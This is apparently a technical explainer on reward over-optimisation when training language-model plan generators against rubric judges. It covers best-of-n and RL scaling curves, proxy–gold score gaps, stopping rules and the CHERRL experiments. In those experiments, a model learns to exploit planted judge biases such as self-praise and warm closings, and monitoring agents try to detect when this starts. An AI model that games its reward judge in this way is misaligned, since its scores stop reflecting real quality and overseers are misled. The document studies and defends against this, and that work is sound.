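The number of candidates belongs on a logarithmic scale, because going from 10 to 100 adds about as much selection pressure as going from 100 to 1,000. A developer can draw the whole curve from one large pool of scored plans. For example, if four plans for a goal are ranked by proxy score, the top plan wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one. The average gold score under best-of-2 is therefore three-sixths of the first plan's gold score, plus two-sixths of the second's and one-sixth of the third's. The same counting works for larger groups.

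*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the formula for best-of-*n*, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The formula overstates the divergence when many plans tie. If a judge passes half of all plans and fails the rest, best-of-1,000 returns a random passing plan, so each passing plan becomes only twice as likely. The true KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.91. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off as *n* grows. Rubric scores often tie, so it is safer to plot scores against *n* than against the formula's value.

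Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so steps are a reasonable axis for plotting a single run. Steps are a poor basis for comparing runs, because 100 steps at a high learning rate can change a generator more than 300 steps at a low one. To compare reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which made the two methods look much more alike. This kind of plot works less well for rubric scores, which bunch up as they approach 100%.

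### The curves from 2022

The gold model that Gao and colleagues used had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions for training the proxy models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers set the starting generator's gold score to zero and wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

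reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy model's unreliable scores on answers unlike those it learned from. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

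In an invented best-of-*n* example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is *d* − 0.2*d*², which peaks at 1.25 when *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. The example also assumes a proxy score of 1.2*d*, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line.

| Candidates | *d* | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
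|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 1.22 | 2.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 4.30 | 1.02 | 3.28 |

A hundred candidates already give 94% of the best possible gold score, so stopping well before the peak costs little here.

The two formulas need separate constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement-learning curve would not peak until *d* reached about 55, a KL divergence of nearly 3,000.

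These constants don't carry over to plans, because they depend on the proxy model's size and training data and come from GPT-3 models that answered general instructions. A rubric judge follows written criteria and usually hasn't learned from the gold judge's verdicts. Gao and colleagues add that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and warn that the curves may not hold for generators that can deliberately manipulate a judge. A developer can expect a curve of similar shape for plans but has to measure where it peaks.

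### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the proxy model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing among answers whose quality is normally distributed, guided only by *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain in quality is at most

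σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. If *p* is 0.01 and *M* is 100,000, the second term is 7.6. Allowing a KL divergence above 7.6, or more than about 5,400 candidates, does not raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 14%.

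To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxy models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest gold score each proxy model achieved with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy model, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for *M* itself. However, log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The tests favoured the square root for larger proxy models trained on clean labels. With noisy labels, it explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

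The revision suggests that developers should base how hard they optimise on how much the judge has learned from trusted comparisons. But the study used no human raters and trained no generators. Its stand-in for reinforcement learning only reweighted answers the starting model had already written. A judge that only follows a rubric also has no obvious *M*. The nearest equivalent may be the number of expert-scored plans used to refine the rubric, which the study didn't test.

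### Why a fall matters more than a gap

If a judge overrates every plan by 15 points, the gap between proxy and gold scores is 15 at every stage, but both judges rank the plans identically. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-*n* cannot lower true quality under such a proxy. Yang and colleagues interpret their rubric-dropout experiments the same way. A fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve up or down but cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so they draw no conclusions from the size of the gap, which was already 29 points in their medical run before it widened to 44.

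A widening gap does not prove that plans are getting worse. In the invented best-of-*n* example, the gap more than tripled between 10 and 1,400 candidates while the gold score kept rising. Random judging error can also widen the gap while the gold score rises.

A fall in the gold score can mislead too if the gold judge's errors change as the generator changes. For example, if the training judge scores plans higher for using tables and the gold judge scores them lower, the gold score may fall as the generator learns to write more tables, even though the content is as good as before. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if both judges overrate confident claims, the gold score can keep rising while the plans get worse.

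Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could also diverge because the gold judge's errors change, so they examined where the judges disagreed. The training judge almost always erred by giving too much credit, and it wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria. Answers from late in training had also become formulaic, which supports the gold judge's lower scores. Having experts compare plans from two checkpoints would be a more direct test.

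### What to log at each check

Four measures cover most of what a developer needs:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Gap | Proxy score minus gold score |
| Change in gap | Current gap minus the starting model's gap |
| Overclaim rate | Share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge marks as not met |
| Rank agreement among top plans | Share of pairs of top plans for the same goal that both judges put in the same order |

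The change in the gap between the training and gold judges' scores removes any fixed bias. The overclaim rate, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the gold judge does not, shows errors that the gap can hide. Suppose a plan has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge credits seven and the gold judge credits five, but only four criteria are credited by both. The overclaim rate is 3/10, but the gap is only 2/10 because the training judge also wrongly refuses one criterion.

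Rank agreement shows whether the judge can still choose well among the best plans. The ten highest-scoring plans for each goal form 45 pairs, and guessing would put half of them in the right order. Tied pairs need to be counted separately. Agreement will be fairly low even for a good judge, because top plans differ little, so the trend is more useful than the level. If agreement is poor from the start, the developer can try asking the judge to compare plans directly. When Landesberg did this with pairs of chat answers, the judge's choices achieved 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1% when it scored each answer separately.

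The log should also include the gold scores and, if the developer can compute them, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap.

### CHERRL: planting a bias to see when exploitation starts

Warning signs of judge exploitation are hard to test in an ordinary training run because nobody knows exactly when the generator began to exploit the judge. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to solve this. They trained Qwen3-4B on rewards from two copies of a larger Qwen model. One copy scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. The other checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the score if it found it. This let the researchers track the score with and without the planted bias.

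The four features were certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers planted each feature in one run on instruction-following and another on medical questions, for eight runs in total. They marked the start of exploitation as the first step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Both conditions depend on where the thresholds are set, so the researchers tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

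Exploitation began in six of the eight runs:

| Questions | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |

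The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. Features with low ratios took longer to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for good answers also spreads the features that tend to accompany them, so the generator soon encounters the bonus for those features. Six runs are too few to confirm this. The size of the bonus also mattered. In the medical run with certain words, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

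Once exploitation had begun, it seemed to spread faster the more easily the generator could produce the feature. When simply asked to include a feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for three of the features but in only 66% for the three-part format. Exploitation spread slowly only in the format run.

If plans behave similarly, a generator will quickly exploit a judge that favors something good plans often contain, such as a long methods section. The generator may take hundreds of steps to discover that the judge also rewards boasting. A developer should therefore keep checking even after a long stretch without problems.

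Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset from training logs. It saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and reward scores, but not the scores without the bias. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut might be, counted how often it appeared at checkpoints in between and narrowed the search. The best version was off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Its largest error, 82 steps, was in the format run, where exploitation emerged gradually. A general coding agent built on the same model was off by 33 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs, whether or not they saw the scores.

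These results show how well the agent can reconstruct a finished run. The agent could compare early answers with later ones, which a live monitor cannot do. The test included only the six runs with exploitation, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate. The planted features were also easy to recognise in the text, whereas an unrealistic claim about feasibility can take many forms.

### A rule for when to stop

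Held-out judges are cheap enough to use often, and experts are more trustworthy but expensive. A stopping rule can use both. Before training, the developer fixes a set of goals and the interval between checks, then follows these steps:

1. At each check, save the generator and have the training judge and the held-out judge score its plans for those goals.
2. Pause training if the held-out score has fallen twice in a row, is at least 4 points below its best and the training judge's score is still rising.
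3. During the pause, have experts compare plans from the best checkpoint and the latest one, without knowing which is which.
4. If the experts confirm the fall, stop and restore the best checkpoint. If they don't, investigate the held-out judge before resuming.
5. Hold an expert audit at fixed intervals even if the held-out score keeps rising, and stop if the experts' score has clearly fallen.

Here is an invented run with a check every 40 steps and a scheduled audit every 160 steps. All scores are out of 100.

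| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge | Experts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 48 | 44 | Start |
| 40 | 60 | 54 | | Continue |
| 80 | 67 | 59 | | Continue |
| 120 | 72 | 58 | | One fall, so continue |
| 160 | 76 | 61 | 54 | Scheduled audit shows a gain, so continue |
| 200 | 79 | 63 | 57 (scored during the pause) | Continue |
| 240 | 82 | 61 | | One fall, so continue |
| 280 | 84 | 58 | 51 | Two falls and 5 points below the best, so pause |

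The experts rate the plans from step 280 six points below those from step 200, so the developer restores the earlier checkpoint. The held-out judge overrated the plans by 4 to 7 points at every audit, but this bias was steady enough that the judge's scores still showed the decline. A rule that set a 10-point limit on the gap between the two judges would have done worse, because it would have stopped the run at step 120, before the best checkpoint.

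The same rule works for revision rounds or for increasing numbers of candidates.

### False alarms and late detection

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule, which stops a run after two consecutive falls, on simulated training curves. Of these curves, 60% peaked and then declined, while the rest improved to the end. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for four falls almost never stopped a run, probably because few checks remained after the peak. Checking after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing, compared with less than 1% when checking after every 30%.

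Real runs are likely to be harder, because these simulated runs either declined after a clear peak or kept improving. If true quality instead levels off and each held-out score contains independent random error, three consecutive scores will fall in order by chance one time in six. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77%. Requiring three consecutive falls instead of two reduces that chance to 23% but delays the detection of a real decline.

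This is why the rule also requires a minimum fall from the best score. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best of ten scores on a flat curve is about 1.5 points too high on average if each has a standard error of one point. A 4-point minimum leaves room for this. False alarms also do less damage under this rule than under one that stops training automatically, because they only lead to an audit.

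The audit can also miss a real decline, so the developer should bring the next audit forward after one that finds no decline. Suppose expert scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores for two plans for the same goal have a correlation of 0.5. Experts would then need to rate both plans for about 87 goals to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point fall.

With a check every 40 steps, the rule cannot take effect until about 80 steps after the peak. The delay wastes computing but does not harm the final plans, because the developer has saved the best checkpoint.

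A delay caused by errors that both judges share is more serious. If the held-out judge in the example had made the same errors, its score might have risen to 66 by step 280, and the rule would not have paused the run. The experts would have discovered the decline only at the scheduled audit at step 320. With no reliable score to show which checkpoint was best, they would then have had to rate plans from several saved checkpoints to find it. More frequent audits would shorten the delay but use more expert time. It takes less expert time to keep the schedule and add an early audit when another warning sign appears, such as a phrase that suddenly becomes common in the top-scoring plans.
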